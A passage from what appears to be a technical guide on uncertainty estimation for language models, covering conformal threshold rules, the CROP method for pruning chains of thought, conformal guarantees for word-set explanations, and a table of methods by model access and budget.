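### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples so that the average rate of some failure stays below a chosen limit, α. They work with any score, but a poor score makes the output less useful. The rule that Cheung and colleagues use applies to any yes-or-no failure that can only become more common as the threshold loosens. It picks the loosest threshold for which

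(1 + number of failures in the labelled examples) / (number of labelled examples + 1) ≤ α

In the example above, a failure could mean showing a user a wrong answer. There are 70 failures in 1,000 labelled answers, and (70 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is 7.1%, so this threshold would satisfy a limit of 7.1%. The limit applies to the share of all questions that lead to a wrong answer being shown, not to the error rate among the answers shown, which is 9.3%. The rule also needs at least 19 labelled answers before any threshold can meet a limit of 5%, even if none of them is a failure.

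The guarantee requires the labelled questions and future ones to be exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and then divided them. A new model version or a change in what users ask can break this assumption.

Cheung and colleagues apply the rule to chains of thought. Their method, CROP, keeps the steps before the first one whose risk score exceeds the threshold, and limits the chance that the kept steps contain an error. In one example, the model had to find what percentage of James's cards are water cards after he starts with 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model gave the new total as 104 because it did not subtract the lost cards. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept the two correct steps before it. A second attempt from there reached the right answer, 33%.

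At a limit of 5%, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps on GSM8K, compared with 77.9% for a method that accepts or rejects whole chains, but the confidence intervals overlap. This approach would suit R5, because both steps in R5 are correct and a second attempt could keep them and apply the discount.

### What the guarantee for explanations promises

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, offer a guarantee for explanations, but they define an explanation as a set of words from the question. Their method works as follows:

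1. Ask the model to rate the importance of each word in the question from 0 to 1.
2. Keep every word with a rating of at least 1 − λ.
3. On n labelled questions, calculate the average share of the words marked as essential by people that the kept set misses.
4. Choose the smallest λ for which this average is at most α − (1 − α)/n.

In the pens example, suppose people mark "twelve", "£2", "three", "25%" and "discount". If λ is 0.4 and the model rates the first four at 0.6 or more but "discount" at 0.5, the set misses one word out of five, a loss of 0.2. The method guarantees that the average loss over new questions is at most α. This holds even if the model's ratings are poor, because the method can always raise λ and keep more words.

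Li and Huai tested this on two medical question datasets with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used loss limits of 0.45 and 0.8, which guaranteed that the word sets would contain at least 55% and 20% of the marked words, respectively. At the 0.45 limit, Gemini's measured loss was 0.44 on one dataset, and its sets averaged about three words on the other. Sets that may miss so many essential words are a weak basis for a medical decision.

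They also made a version for questions with noisy wording. It considers the synonyms that could replace each word and uses the highest importance rating. This keeps the guarantee valid for a limited number of substitutions but makes the sets slightly larger.

Neither version guarantees that the answer is correct or that the explanation is faithful. A model could rate "25%" and "discount" as highly important, yet ignore both and answer £8. Its explanation would still score well. The human marks record what people consider essential, which may differ from what the model used. The guarantee also doesn't cover chains of thought.

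Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, come closer to what most users would want. Their method returns a set of responses and limits the chance that none of them has both a correct answer and valid reasoning. The set can also contain wrong answers, so the user still has to choose among the responses, and someone has to define valid reasoning for the labelled examples. The method is grey-box. It needs the probability of each response and the probability of its answer given its reasoning, so it can't run on the leading commercial models that return only text.

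### Choosing by access, question type and budget

The choices in the table are starting points. Those for text-only access rest mostly on Wang and Zhang's results, and the others rest mostly on the comparisons of model internals, so each still needs testing on the user's own questions.

| Access and task | With one request | With five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, short open-ended answers | VPD | VPD averaged over five responses; SteerConf or DiNCo |
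| Text only, multiple choice | VPD | VPD averaged over five responses; T3 or UF |
| Text only, maths or logic | VPD after step-by-step reasoning | Agreement; PathWeight if the steps are visible |
| Text only, long answers | – | SelfCheckGPT; semantic entropy for each claim |
| Token probabilities, answer without reasoning | Probability of the answer | Agreement, as a check |
| Token probabilities, answer after reasoning | Token-level uncertainty over the chain | Agreement combined with token-level uncertainty |
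| Hidden states and plenty of marked answers | A probe | A probe combined with agreement |

Five VPD responses are a sensible default for most users with text-only access. They take no more requests than plain agreement, and they had the lowest average calibration error in the benchmark for both kinds of question. SteerConf had almost the same AUROC on open-ended questions, but its scores may need rescaling. For users limited to one request, taking one VPD response instead of five lowers AUROC by about 0.05.

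When samples often disagree on maths and logic problems, PathWeight is worth trying, but only on the questions where they disagree. If the provider hides the reasoning, the user should test the score on worked steps in the visible answer.

There is little reason to choose CoTA for detecting wrong answers to short questions. Topo-UQ is harder to judge because it hasn't had a comparable test. Topo-UQ suits someone studying how a model breaks down problems, but a user who wants to flag errors should first check that its 60 requests flag them better than 60 ordinary samples do.

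When two methods perform about equally well, the one that takes fewer requests is easier to retest after the provider changes the model. A quick first check, which requires no labels, is to sample five answers to each of a few hundred questions and see whether how often all five agree has changed. A large change is a good reason to grade a new sample of answers and set the threshold again.
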